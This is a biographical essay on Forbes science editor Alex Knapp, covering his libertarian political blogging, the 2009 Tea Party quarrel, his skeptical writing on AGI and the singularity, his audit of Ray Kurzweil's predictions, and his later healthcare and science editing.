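# Alex Knapp: from the Heretical Ideas blog to science editor at Forbes

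## Who is Alex Knapp, and what did he write as a political blogger?

Alex Knapp is an American journalist who oversees science and healthcare coverage at the business magazine Forbes. He studied biochemistry and then law, worked as a patent lawyer, and blogged about politics for roughly a decade, at first purely as a hobby. He joined the magazine in 2011, according to his Forbes author page, *Alex Knapp*. His own reporting covers the business of science, particularly healthcare, commercial spaceflight and quantum computing, according to his Milken Institute speaker biography, *Alex Knapp*.

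Some of Knapp's early work at Forbes was futurism, writing that forecasts how technology and society will develop. Transhumanism, which supporters abbreviate as H+, is the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits such as aging and the present range of intelligence. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to foresee. Many versions of that prediction depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A group blog, a term relevant to his years as a political blogger, is a site where several regular writers post under their own names.

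The fullest account of Knapp's education is *Alex Knapp*, a profile on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. He earned a bachelor's degree in biochemistry from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts in 2001, with a minor in law and technology and a humanities concentration in the philosophy of religion. He earned a law degree from the University of Kansas School of Law in 2004.

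The psychologist Jonathan Wai, who studies gifted students, interviewed Knapp in February 2012 and published the conversation as questions and answers in *How Do We Get Kids To Want To Be Einstein?* (Wai, 2012). Knapp recalled debating in high school, writing a small piece for the local newspaper and then working on his college paper. He credited his legal and scientific training with making him a concise writer. He also said that he had started blogging around the time he got to law school and had been doing it for more than ten years. That would put his first posts in early 2002 at the latest, a year or more before the first blog that anyone has connected with him by name.

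### Heretical Ideas and the blogs of 2003

That blog was Heretical Ideas, which dates from March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq. Facebook and Twitter did not exist yet, so readers found political blogs largely through links from other blogs.

Outside the Beltway, which Knapp later joined, gained early readers through links from other blogs. James Joyner, a former Army officer with academic training in national security policy, started the site on January 31, 2003, during the debate leading up to the Iraq War. Scott Ott of ScrappleFace and Stephen Green of VodkaPundit noticed it early, which led to its first "InstaLanche" on March 13, six weeks after launch. This was bloggers' slang for the flood of visitors that followed a link from Instapundit, the widely read blog of law professor Glenn Reynolds. The site's history, *About OTB*, describes blogging at the time as communal,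 with far more linking between sites than was normal even four or five years later. Bloggers also wrote a great deal about blogging itself, including who ranked where and whose traffic had jumped. A blogger who wanted readers therefore had good reason to praise other bloggers or pick fights with them.

Little is on record about what Knapp wrote at Heretical Ideas. *New Writers at OTB*, Joyner's announcement that Knapp was joining his site, describes him as an attorney who had written at Heretical Ideas since March 2003, with interests ranging from the Iraq War to comic books. Joyner had read Knapp since his own first days as a blogger, thought of him as a contemporary, and placed him in a "center-right-libertarian" milieu. Knapp later wrote that he had supported the invasion at the time, so he began the blog as a supporter of the war, in its first month. How he argued for the war there, and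 for how long, is unknown, as is the date the blog ended. Joyner wrote of the blog as still active, and Knapp's later biographies at Forbes and the Lifeboat Foundation don't mention it.

### Outside the Beltway

Joyner's site became a group blog in November 2004, when he went on vacation and left it to five guest writers, who stayed on after he returned. By its own description, the site has a mostly classical liberal outlook, meaning support for free trade, limited government and respect for human rights. It won a "Best Blog" award from an institute at George Washington University in 2006 and was a finalist in the major blog category of the 2008 Weblog Awards.

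Knapp arrived with two other established bloggers, Robert Prather and Chris Lawrence. Prather had a master's degree in economics and ran a blog called Insults Unpunished. Lawrence, a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Mississippi, ran Signifying Nothing. Joyner hoped that having more writers would relieve everyone of the pressure to "crank out content" and leave each of them time for the subjects he cared about.

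His readers took more interest in where the newcomers stood. One complained that the site had been drifting left for six months and that the "tree hugging" had already begun. One of the recruits, apparently Prather, whose interests included environmental issues, replied that he supported the Iraq war and despised the United Nations, and asked which of these was a leftist position. Another reader, Brock, asked whether Joyner really classified Knapp as center-right. "Well, I am a libertarian," Knapp replied, adding that he often got put in the center-right. Joyner conceded that the label was fuzzy. He had used it as shorthand for people who favored a strong defense and a small government, emphasized positions that appealed more to Republicans than to Democrats, and did not fit the traditional Republican mold.

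Knapp joined Outside the Beltway in June 2005, according to the author note under *Tea Parties, Going Galt, Iraq, and Delicious Irony*, one of his 2009 posts there. But Joyner's undated announcement seems to date from the winter of 2005–06, because the recruit who defended himself in the comments had by then been reading the site for nearly three years. According to the same note, Knapp wrote some 700 posts through January 2013. That is about eight a month on either starting date, a steady output for someone with a legal career and then a full-time job in journalism. He kept contributing to the political blog for more than a year after Forbes hired him.

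### The Tea Party dispute of March 2009

The *Delicious Irony* post appeared in the second month of the Obama presidency. Congress had just passed a large economic stimulus package, and conservatives were holding "Tea Party" protests against it. Some bloggers on the right were talking of "going Galt". The phrase refers to Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which John Galt leads the country's most productive people on strike against a state that lives off their work. In 2009, "going Galt" meant threatening to work or earn less in protest at taxes and government spending.

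Knapp thought the two movements were largely the same people, and he found them funny. He mostly argued that they were inconsistent, and said little about the merits of the stimulus. He wrote at Outside the Beltway that the largest fiscal component of the package was a tax cut, which would mostly benefit people in the protesters' own income brackets. He added that the bloggers cheering the protests had also cheered the invasion of Iraq. They had accepted $650 billion of government intervention for what he now called an unnecessary war, but balked at paying for bridges, for state budgets, or for "making sure that Americans don't get covered in lava". The lava joke referred to Bobby Jindal, the Republican governor of Louisiana, who had recently mocked the stimulus for including money to monitor volcanoes.

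Knapp then criticized Glenn Reynolds, of Instapundit, and his wife, who were among the loudest promoters of going Galt. He pointed out that both had jobs that depended on public money, Reynolds as a law professor at a state university and his wife in forensic psychiatry.

Knapp's broader criticism was recognizably libertarian. The United States, he wrote, had not had anything approaching a free market for decades. Cities had taxed the middle class to build stadiums for sports teams worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The military kept hiring the contractor KBR even though it could not account for billions it had already received. Over eight years, the Republican Party had tilted the tax and regulatory codes further toward large public corporations and against small businesses. Nobody had mailed tea bags to a city council over any of this. He called the protest "unprincipled partisan hackery"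 because a principled one would have been under way throughout the Bush years.

In a parenthetical disclosure, he wrote, "At the time, I did support the Iraq invasion, which in hindsight was stupid." He added that he was skeptical of the stimulus as passed but had not opposed the idea of one.

The comments under the post contain better objections than the one that later drew the most attention. A reader named Boyd said that opposing a policy from which you would personally gain is acting on principle. Knapp answered that he had meant only that the protesters' signs complained of tax increases. When another reader, Dave Schuler, remarked that nobody had proposed a real tax cut in eight years, only taxes put off until later, Knapp conceded the point with "Touche". A commenter signing as C Stanley made two arguments. The first was that people generally see the faults of a policy more clearly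 when the other party adopts it, which makes them inconsistent but not necessarily wrong. The second was that there is a principle behind paying for wars and not for bridges, since defense is a federal responsibility in a way that local building is not. Knapp replied only to the second, saying that much of the Iraq money had gone on infrastructure, schools and police, which the stimulus would pay for at home. That is a fair criticism of anyone who defended the whole Iraq budget as defense, but it doesn't answer the first argument, which is the one that matters if the question is whether the stimulus was a good idea.

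His test of timing also leaves out some earlier opposition. He wrote that he could recall no protests when the Bush administration began TARP, the 2008 bank rescue. There were no Tea Parties then, but most House Republicans had voted against the first version of the bill. The commentator Andrew Sullivan, who cited Knapp's post in making a similar case, was more careful and acknowledged that some of the protesters had complained under Bush.

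Knapp's longest reply was to a hostile reader who asked, among many other things, how someone might reduce the middle class to poverty. Knapp said there were two ways. The first was to create a Marxist state. He described the second at length, and its opposite is the closest thing in the exchange to a program of his own. To impoverish the middle class, he would write tax codes and regulations that favored multinational conglomerates, until small firms could compete only by becoming publicly traded corporations. He would leave shareholders powerless over the companies they owned, pass bankruptcy laws that punished people for misfortunes beyond their control, and protect monopolies by requiring licenses for trades such as cosmetology and undertaking. He would also abolish estate taxes to protect inherited wealth against new wealth.

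Most of that list is standard libertarian opinion, and the attack on occupational licensing is especially typical. The estate tax item is an exception, because Republicans had campaigned for years to abolish the tax and most libertarians agreed with them. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that taxes would eventually have to rise if the government was to be responsible, and that Republicans had led the way for thirty years in spending more while taxing less. These views help explain why Brock had objected to the label "center-right". The list also shows a lawyer's habits, since nearly every item is a defect in some body of law.

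He readily gave details in these replies, but they were not always right. The same reader blamed the stimulus act for the bonuses that the insurer AIG paid after its rescue, and Knapp replied that the reader was confusing the act with TARP. But the stimulus act had amended TARP's rules on pay and exempted bonus contracts already signed, so the reader was closer to the truth than Knapp acknowledged.

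The attack from outside came from William Jacobson, a law professor at Cornell, on his blog Legal Insurrection. His post *Confused Blogger Hates Tea Parties* focused on the parenthesis about Iraq, in which Knapp had mocked the war's "cheerleaders" and then admitted to having supported it. Jacobson argued that a cheerleader had the courage to stand behind a conviction, while a supporter went along with political opinion. He wrote a mock apology for Knapp to publish a year later, when he expected the Tea Parties to have been proved right. He also suspected Knapp of seeking traffic and accused him of "Sitemeter Envy", after a popular counter of blog visitors. When he found that Outside the Beltway thanked Instapundit on its history page for that first rush of readers in 2003, he changed his headline to "Instalanche Loving Blog Hates Instapundit".

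Knapp replied in the comments there. He said he didn't know his traffic numbers because Joyner handled that and he just posted. The 2003 link had come when Joyner was running the site alone. On Iraq, Knapp said that he had changed his mind when he discovered that the facts were not what he had thought, and asked, "What do you do, sir?", borrowing a line often credited to the economist John Maynard Keynes. His opponent in the thread replied that Knapp had set out to mock people and was now taking offense at having his own hypocrisy pointed out. Knapp answered that hypocrisy means preaching something you have no intention of following, which is different from changing your mind.

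Knapp's defense, that he had changed his mind, works for him. He had disclosed the change unprompted, in the same post, and had called his earlier view stupid. When his opponent objected that a mistake made in good faith is not stupidity, he half agreed ("Fair enough to an extent") but said he still blamed himself for not foreseeing how the war would go. But the protesters could use the same defense. A voter who had tolerated Bush's deficits but would not tolerate Obama's might also have changed his mind. JKB, a commenter at Outside the Beltway, had said roughly this, arguing that people can reach a point where they will no longer tolerate what they once did. Knapp answered that it was suspicious that they had reached that point just as the other party took power. That is a reason, perhaps a good one, to doubt their sincerity, but it is a weaker charge than his original one.

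Knapp's argument about Reynolds and his wife was weaker. In a comment at Legal Insurrection, he wrote that she consulted for law enforcement and the courts and would have no income without a justice system. He said he objected only to people who took a salary from taxpayers and then turned against the idea of paying taxes and supporting government, not to public employees in general or to those among them who believed in capitalism. Hardly anyone in the dispute had gone that far. His opponent had already argued that a professor at a state university could object to trillions of dollars of new debt without objecting to government itself. Another commenter then pointed out that even ardent libertarians want the state to run courts, and that by Knapp's logic no honest conservative could practice law.

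Knapp also claimed Rand's support. He had read *Atlas Shrugged* several times, counted her among his favorite authors, and was sure that she "would have given it to them harder than I did". A later commenter pointed to a passage where Rand said that a scientist may rightly accept government grants as long as he opposes the welfare state. By that standard, Reynolds was entitled to his salary because he protested, which is nearly the opposite of what Knapp had assumed.

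The quarrel changed no one's position that week, though Knapp came to state his view of the stimulus slightly more firmly. He had been skeptical in his post, then said flatly at Legal Insurrection that he did not support the stimulus. Three years later he told Wai that online comments and debates helped hone his thinking and had sometimes changed his mind. By then he wrote mostly about science and technology, and blogging had become his living.

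## How did he come to write about futurism and transhumanism, and what did he argue?

Knapp began writing regularly about the future of technology in 2011, when Forbes hired him as a blogger. He called his blog Robot Overlords. The magazine had launched new blogs on its website in August 2010, using the platform of True/Slant, a network of independent writers it had recently bought. True/Slant let its writers cover whatever they liked, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Forbes.com Gets a New Slant* (2010). Knapp found much the same freedom at Forbes, writing in May 2011 that the editors interfered very little.

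That spring, Futurismic, an online magazine of science fiction and speculation, reported that Forbes had hired Knapp. Its post, *Forbes acquires cigar-chompin’ H+ blogger*, placed him on the "transhumanist/disruptive-tech/speculative-futures beat". The editor had heard about the hiring from Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who was arguing with Knapp by June. The editor expected readers to groan at "another naive singularitarian with a blog", but asked them to give Knapp a chance because he seemed much less starry-eyed than some of the regulars. An unsigned reply under the post, evidently Knapp's, objected only to the joke about cigars.

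The transhumanist label came from Futurismic. Knapp described his own focus as "the technology of the future", meaning new research and products, along with the ways people use technology and the trouble it can cause. Talking Biz News' *What writers owe their audience* (2011) reprinted the passage. He did not call himself a transhumanist in that passage, and his best-known posts on the subject are skeptical.

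No account by Knapp of how his interest in futurism began has come to light, and neither has any earlier post of his on the subject. A run of 2010 headlines in Outside the Beltway's *Posts by Alex Knapp* covers Senate races, immigration enforcement, the Gulf oil spill and hostility to Muslims. The closest to technology is a post on building a better $500 computer. His biochemistry degree probably made him wary of loose claims about brains and cures, and science fiction and comic books probably helped draw him to the subject, though both links are inferences. In one early Forbes post he mentioned Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Stephen Byerley, the politician in Isaac Asimov's stories who may be a robot, without explaining either.

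His one known tie to organized futurism is a place on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, which published his biography. The foundation encourages scientific progress while looking for ways to survive its misuse, particularly in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. It takes seriously the idea that technology is heading toward a singularity. Its advisory boards are very large, so a seat on one is weak evidence of a member's beliefs. The foundation lists ten of his articles, from about 2012, on subjects such as solar flares, IBM chips, a LEGO space shuttle and why the world would not end in 2012.

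### Djinn and the Fukushima reactors

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within two weeks, AGI researcher Ben Goertzel was arguing that AGI could prevent such disasters. The Kurzweil Library's *Could AGI prevent future nuclear disasters?* (2011) summarizes his case. Goertzel argued that reactors are specialized machines, and that predicting how they would behave in every unlikely event takes more expert labor than is practical. An "artificial nuclear scientist" would have had time to simulate huge earthquakes and tidal waves, and those simulations would very likely have led to better reactor designs that prevented the disaster. He added that AI could operate robots in high radiation and might discover safer sources of power.

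Knapp replied with a lightly altered version of Goertzel's article, titled "Could Djinn Prevent Future Nuclear Disasters?" He replaced "AGI" with "Djinn" and had the researchers look for magic lamps, and the argument read just as well. He called the original "pure fantasy, masquerading as a serious proposal", and complained that Goertzel had not explained how anyone would build such an intelligence, how it would get from general intelligence to modeling complex systems, or what the limits of such modeling were.

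Substituting a djinn for AGI works because Goertzel's argument uses only one property of AGI, the ability to run excellent simulations cheaply, and the djinn is assumed to have it too. It is a fair criticism of the article, which describes what a sufficiently capable helper would be good for but gives no reason to expect one. However, the test can't show that AGI is as unlikely as a djinn. Somebody in 1890 could have described the uses of a flying machine, and "flying carpet" would have fitted every sentence. Whether a machine is feasible depends on evidence about the machine, which an essay on its benefits may leave out.

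Knapp partly allowed for this. He said he didn't know whether the author had dealt with the technical problems elsewhere, and he concluded only that AGI was not a practical solution "for the moment". His complaint that the article never discussed how to develop AGI may have been too strong, since The Kurzweil Library's summary lists three current projects. One was Goertzel's own OpenCog, which aimed at robots with human-level intelligence by 2023. Still, listing projects and a target date does not explain how the projects would reach their goals.

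A more direct objection emerged in August 2011, too late for Knapp to use. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could reach the site, but had not raised its defenses. So the company already had something like the warning that Goertzel wanted a machine to produce.

### The likelihood of the singularity

Three months later Knapp joined a larger argument. The science fiction writer Charles Stross had published an essay against the singularity, which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought to a wide audience on June 22. Stross did not rule out a runaway machine intelligence, but he thought it unlikely, partly because people want machines that serve them rather than machines with minds of their own. He expected "increasingly solicitous machines" instead. Anissimov replied that Stross must be one of very few nonreligious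 thinkers who believed human-level AI was impossible, but Stross had not said that.

The next day, in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?*, Knapp (2011) discussed Stross's doubts about human-level AI and some of the backlash against them. Over the next two days, he planned to cover uploading minds into computers and living in a simulation.

He began with hardware, arguing that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would run out in roughly a decade and a half, and that general-purpose quantum computers would not arrive soon enough to take over. The quantum machine that the company D-Wave was then selling handled only optimization problems. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had already answered this kind of argument in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which describes Moore's law as the fifth in a series of computing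 technologies, each of which took over as progress in the previous one slowed, and says three-dimensional chips come next. Even if Knapp was right about Moore's law, his argument also needs the premise that a human-level machine would require more computing power than chips would reach by the mid-2020s, which the end of Moore's law doesn't establish.

Knapp then played down two famous machine victories. He wrote that computers did not play "human-level" chess. They were better than people at tactics, he said, but "woefully deficient at strategy", which was why grandmasters still beat or drew with them. This was out of date in 2011. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ games to ½. The next year Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, by 4 to 2. Kramnik drew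 four games and won none. Grandmasters could still draw games, but any strategic weakness left in the best programs was no longer enough for people to win matches. Knapp's better point in the same passage, which did not depend on the computers losing, was that they were chess-solving machines with no general intelligence.

The other victory came in February 2011, when Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Knapp, who had watched, attributed the win mainly to Watson's speed on the buzzer, and noticed that it did worse as the questions became more abstract. Speed did matter, because its opponents knew most of the same answers. But Watson also had to interpret the clues, many of which relied on puns and indirect hints, and answer correctly. Knapp accepted that computers were good at calculation and memory, but thought they were much weaker at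 recognizing patterns, handling ambiguity and learning.

Knapp's examples rested on a claim that nobody knew how people think. He argued that nobody could therefore measure the distance between human and machine intelligence, and he called Anissimov's suggestion that engineers could work around the problem "just magical thinking". He pointed to apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots, which can solve problems by reasoning but whose intelligence, he said, differs from ours in kind rather than in level. Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011) calls this argument "neurological exceptionalism", the idea that human consciousness grows out of having a human body and is too complex for hardware alone to reproduce. The animals support Knapp's case less than he supposed, because if evolution has produced several quite different kinds of intelligence, then intelligence does not require a human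 brain, and perhaps engineers could produce another kind. Knapp expected ignorance about intelligence and consciousness to hold AI back for a long time, and his guess was centuries.

Anissimov's reply is the best-remembered part of the exchange. He wrote that nobody had to copy a bird to achieve flight, a fish to build a submarine, or a horse to build a car. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI must reproduce the brain, but Knapp's objection was slightly different. The people who built airplanes had measured lift and drag, and he doubted that anyone had comparable principles for intelligence. A commenter put this objection to Anissimov more sharply than Knapp did. Theorists had already defined ideal intelligence in the abstract as AIXI, an imaginary agent that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express and needs unlimited computing power to do it. The commenter thought it might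 be harder to build a useful approximation of AIXI than to understand the human mind. Another commenter replied that this underrated the theory's practical value.

The tone worsened for a while. Goertzel argued with Knapp in the comments at Forbes, Anissimov applauded him on his own blog, and Knapp apologized for the phrase "magical thinking". Anissimov then argued instead that people reason so badly about probability that even the stupidest AIs can teach them a great deal. In a reply quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, Knapp said he had been arguing all along that computers would get good at things people are bad at, and so complement them. But he questioned the scientific basis for AGI, because he thought people had little chance of designing an artificial general intelligence without knowing the physical principles of general intelligence.

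Futurismic compared this with a dispute then under way between the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Chomsky objected to imitating a system without understanding why it works, while Norvig held that statistical analysis of enough data could produce the same results without that understanding. Knapp was on Chomsky's side, and his estimate of centuries depended on that side being right about engineering as well as science.

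That estimate has held up poorly. By 2026 AI models were writing software and proving new mathematical theorems. Engineers had built them largely as Norvig would have expected, by training them on enormous amounts of data without first understanding how human intelligence works.

### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil had much shorter timelines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated forecast that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and his prediction that the singularity will come in 2045. Bill Gates had called him the best at predicting the future of AI, so his track record was a large part of the case for believing him. On March 20, 2012, Knapp reviewed 12 of the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, under the headline *Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2009 Were Mostly Inaccurate*.

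One of the 12 predictions was that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, with falling prices spreading beyond the computer industry because computing affected almost every sector. Knapp judged it "Wrong in every way." The New Atlantis, a journal whose bloggers had been meaning to do a similar audit, picked out that verdict as a favorite. Knapp wrote that the tech bubble had burst soon after the book appeared and that a decade of stagnation followed. He added that better computing had arguably made possible the financial instruments behind the crash. The prediction of steady growth was wrong, but Knapp's remark about financial instruments somewhat undercuts his "in every way," because it is an example of computing deeply affecting another sector, as Kurzweil had said it would.

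Kurzweil replied the next day, and Knapp published the response in full. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reproduces much of it, including several of Knapp's grades as Kurzweil reported them. Knapp had called the speech recognition prediction "not even close". Kurzweil answered that people were dictating texts and emails to their phones all the time, but this showed only that some text was created by dictation, and he had predicted that most would be. Kurzweil himself had scored the prediction as partially correct. Knapp had also marked as wrong a prediction that musicians would routinely play along with computers, and Kurzweil cited *Guitar Hero*, a game in which players press buttons in time to a recording. Kurzweil's reply was stronger on medicine. Knapp had rejected the claim that bioengineered treatments had cut deaths from cancer and heart disease, apparently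 taking bioengineering to mean gene therapy. Kurzweil pointed out that stem cell treatments count too, though this left open whether they had reduced mortality by 2009.

Kurzweil's broader objection was that Knapp had looked at 12 predictions out of 147. By his own count, 115 of these were entirely correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning that they came true in 2010 or 2011, for a total of 86 percent. He scored 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The New Atlantis warned readers that Kurzweil had cited a detailed report for these figures without mentioning that he wrote it. Although he had scored his own predictions, the warning was a little unfair, since he called it "my report" further down.

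Kurzweil had made an earlier tally, which John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them, or 94 percent, correct or essentially correct. He had sent those figures to Anissimov, who in January 2010 had listed seven of the 2009 predictions as apparently wrong. Knapp and Anissimov, his opponent of the previous summer, held similar views on this subject.

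In January 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, published a larger and more independent test, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, judged 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at self-assessment. Knapp's "mostly inaccurate" fits the second group's ratings but is slightly too strong for the first group's. The software engineer Dan Luu, reviewing a number of futurists years later, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent.

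Scores can differ this much because they depend heavily on the grading rules. Even the number of predictions in the book depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction might have given him nothing. When Armstrong first graded ten predictions by himself, he found five at least partly true, while a reader who required every part of a prediction to be true scored the same ten at only 10 to 20 percent.

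Vague wording leaves just as much room for interpretation. Kurzweil had written that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he defended this by counting iPods clipped to a blouse and phones in a shirt pocket. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were commonly used in 2009, although his own report quotes analysts who expected one main type to reach 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Graders can also wrongly mark a prediction false because they don't know what is already on sale. Phone apps that translated speech existed by the end of 2009, but someone who had never seen one could easily have made that mistake. Kurzweil was not always lenient, and he scored his prediction about self-driving cars as wrong even though Google's had covered more than 200,000 miles by the time he answered Knapp.

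Kurzweil has said that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his own to suit the world that would exist when he finished them. A prediction that comes true several years late is not much use for that purpose. His admirers still see foresight in his predictions about dictation and live translation, which became common some years after 2009.

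## How did his work at Forbes change after 2011?

Knapp at first worked mainly on social media at Forbes and also wrote a blog, but within nine years he was running the magazine's science and healthcare coverage. He started as social media editor in 2011 and became an associate editor in 2015 and a senior editor in April 2020, according to OnePitch's *Coffee with a Journalist* (2021), a podcast about how reporters work and which pitches they like.

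### Robot Overlords

As social media editor, Knapp looked for new ways to reach readers and steer them to Forbes articles that might interest them. He was also a staff writer, and in that role he wrote the blog Robot Overlords. It mainly covered new research, technology, startups and inventive ways of solving problems, but according to his Lifeboat Foundation profile, he also digressed into "pretty much everything", including books, art, music, comics, religion and politics.

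In early 2012, Wai introduced their interview by quoting Knapp's two aims for the blog: to look past press releases to the actual science, and to make "educated guesses about the future that don't devolve into wishful thinking or fantasy." The second aim fits his dispute with believers in the singularity the previous summer and the audit of Kurzweil he published a month after the interview.

The first aim was harder to keep up at a blogger's pace. Most of the ten articles on his Lifeboat profile concern news from late February and early March 2012, so he probably wrote them within a few weeks. Four have NASA in the title. One reported that a stolen NASA laptop had contained commands for the International Space Station, and another that the agency had found an atmosphere around one of Saturn's moons. Two more covered IBM, which had built an optical chip that could transfer a trillion bits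 per second and had announced progress in quantum computing. Judging by the titles, several of these stories began as announcements by the organizations themselves. "IBM Paves The Way Towards Scalable Quantum Computing" could have been the company's own headline. IBM's researchers had kept quantum states intact for up to about a tenth of a millisecond, which was a real advance at the time but a long way from a useful machine.

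The same list includes a piece about flying robots that played the James Bond theme at a TED conference, and "Five Leadership Lessons From James T. Kirk", which drew management advice from the captain in *Star Trek*. One lesson was to keep advisers who see the world differently from one another, as Kirk did with Spock and Dr. McCoy. Knapp also put together a weekly "Geek Playlist" of music, and he had just started a science fiction book club with his Forbes colleague Erik Kain. None of the ten titles is about a drug, a hospital or a biotech company.

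He did write about research on people, including a study of gifted students by Wai and Martha Putallaz, which led Wai to contact him. Knapp had taken part in the Duke University talent search behind the study, so it included his own data. He told Wai that the most interesting scientist he had interviewed was Bradley Voytek, a young neuroscientist in San Francisco who blogged, published conventional research and used zombies to explain the brain to the public. Knapp thought Voytek represented the future of science.

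In another article from this period, "Chess, Art, Robots, And The Future of Science", Knapp hoped that robots would take over the endless repetition of experiments with minor changes, freeing scientists to interpret the data. Wai objected that young scientists learn by doing hands-on work for someone else. Knapp agreed that training had to include practical work, especially building prototypes and running an experiment for the first time, and said he wanted to remove only the grunt work. This doesn't fully answer Wai's objection, because beginners also learn to notice when an experiment has gone wrong by repeating it.

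He also told Wai that inventing an algorithm took creativity and an artistic sense, and that computers were probably "a long way from ever being good at" it. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaTensor found ways to multiply some matrices in fewer steps than any method people had devised.

### From science and games to science and healthcare

The author note on his old posts at Outside the Beltway, where he had stopped contributing in January 2013, gives his Forbes title as associate editor "for science and games". The title fits his earlier writing about quantum computers and *Star Trek* on the same blog. It did not yet include healthcare, though he may well have been covering it.

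By the spring of 2020 he was directing both science and healthcare coverage. Forbes announced his promotion in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, in a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. In the memo, management described healthcare as the most important beat in the world, called his promotion "the epitome of a battlefield promotion" and said he had been "absolutely crushing it". The memo praised nearly everyone it mentioned, so it is weak evidence of how good the coverage was, but better evidence of what he did. He was already in charge of the coverage when he was promoted, and he now had a new reporter under him, Katie Jennings, who had covered healthcare policy for Politico.

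The pandemic probably did much to determine Knapp's specialty by making virology and clinical trials business news. He had studied biochemistry and worked as a patent lawyer, a background unusually useful for covering drug companies, whose value depends on whether a molecule works and how long a patent keeps competitors from selling it.

As senior editor, he helps plan the program for several Forbes events, according to his Milken Institute biography. The institute also lists him on a panel called "A Prescribed Reinvention of America's Refills". He still reports and writes, but much of his job is now choosing and shaping other people's work.

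Part of that job is the science and healthcare categories of Under 30, the magazine's annual selection of young people it considers promising. This is a kind of forecasting too, though it doesn't require predictions with dates. An editor choosing young healthcare founders has to judge companies whose treatments may be years away from a decisive trial. At that stage, money raised and prestigious backers are much easier to check than whether the science will hold up, and they can make a weak idea look strong.

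### Drugs, animal tests and InnovationRx

Knapp has also written the healthcare newsletter InnovationRx with Amy Feldman, another senior editor. Feldman moved to the healthcare beat in November 2024, according to *Forbes senior editor Feldman switches to health care* (Roush, 2024). She had covered industrial innovation and climate technology, with features on greenhouse gas smuggling and the billionaire automating Walmart's warehouses. She also edited the magazine's list of startups that might reach a billion-dollar valuation. Her experience was in covering how companies grow, while Knapp had spent years covering research.

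Knapp has covered for Forbes the attempt to replace animal tests of new drugs with AI and miniature organs. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to make animal testing the exception in drug development. According to Donald Ingber in *FDA Announces Plan to Phase Out Animal Testing. Will That Work?*, the FDA hoped to improve safety, shorten development, cut costs and spare animals. Ingber helped invent one of the main alternatives and so has a stake in its success, but even he warned that there was a long way to go.

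There are two main kinds of miniature organ. An organoid is a small cluster of human cells, usually grown from stem cells, that organizes itself into something like liver or gut tissue. An organ-on-a-chip is a small device with narrow channels lined with living human cells. Researchers pump fluid through the channels to imitate blood flow, add a drug and watch for damage. Before testing new molecules on any tissue, a company can use an AI model trained on results for known compounds to estimate from each molecule's structure whether it is likely to be toxic, then drop the worst candidates.

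The main argument for switching is that animal tests are poor predictors of what happens in people. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although they have passed animal tests. Better safety tests could prevent only some of these failures, because many of the drugs fail for lack of benefit, and some because the company runs out of money. The new methods also have limits. A liver chip can show that a drug harms liver cells, but it will miss harm that depends on the immune system, on hormones or on several organs acting together over months. AI models are least reliable for molecules unlike those in their training data, and companies looking for a new kind of drug often work with such molecules. For drug companies and their investors, much depends on which of these tests regulators will accept in place of an animal study, and how soon.

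### The Prototype

In September 2024 Knapp got a regular column of his own again when Forbes launched The Prototype, a weekly newsletter on science and technology. In his introduction, reprinted in *Forbes launching “Prototype” newsletter* (Roush, 2024), he promised to talk to scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs about the research behind the biggest technology stories of "five years from now", such as drugs to lengthen the lives of people and dogs, asteroid mining and quantum computing. This was a much shorter horizon than in some of his earlier writing, where he had argued about what machines might do in centuries.

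He also meant to explain the science behind each week's news, and gave an example. Two astronauts who had flown to the International Space Station on a Boeing spacecraft were still there, he wrote, and "one reason" was that Boeing's spacesuits don't work with SpaceX's vehicles. The suits were a real but minor reason. NASA had sent the Boeing craft home empty because it did not trust the thrusters, and the astronauts then had to wait for seats on a SpaceX flight that would not return until the following year. The suits were still a good example of how a small engineering choice can matter in an emergency.

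The newsletter would also offer productivity tips based on research. His first was that people are more likely to remember something if they write it down by hand. Some studies of students taking notes support this, but at least one careful replication of the best-known experiment did not find the advantage, so he stated the claim more firmly than the evidence allowed.

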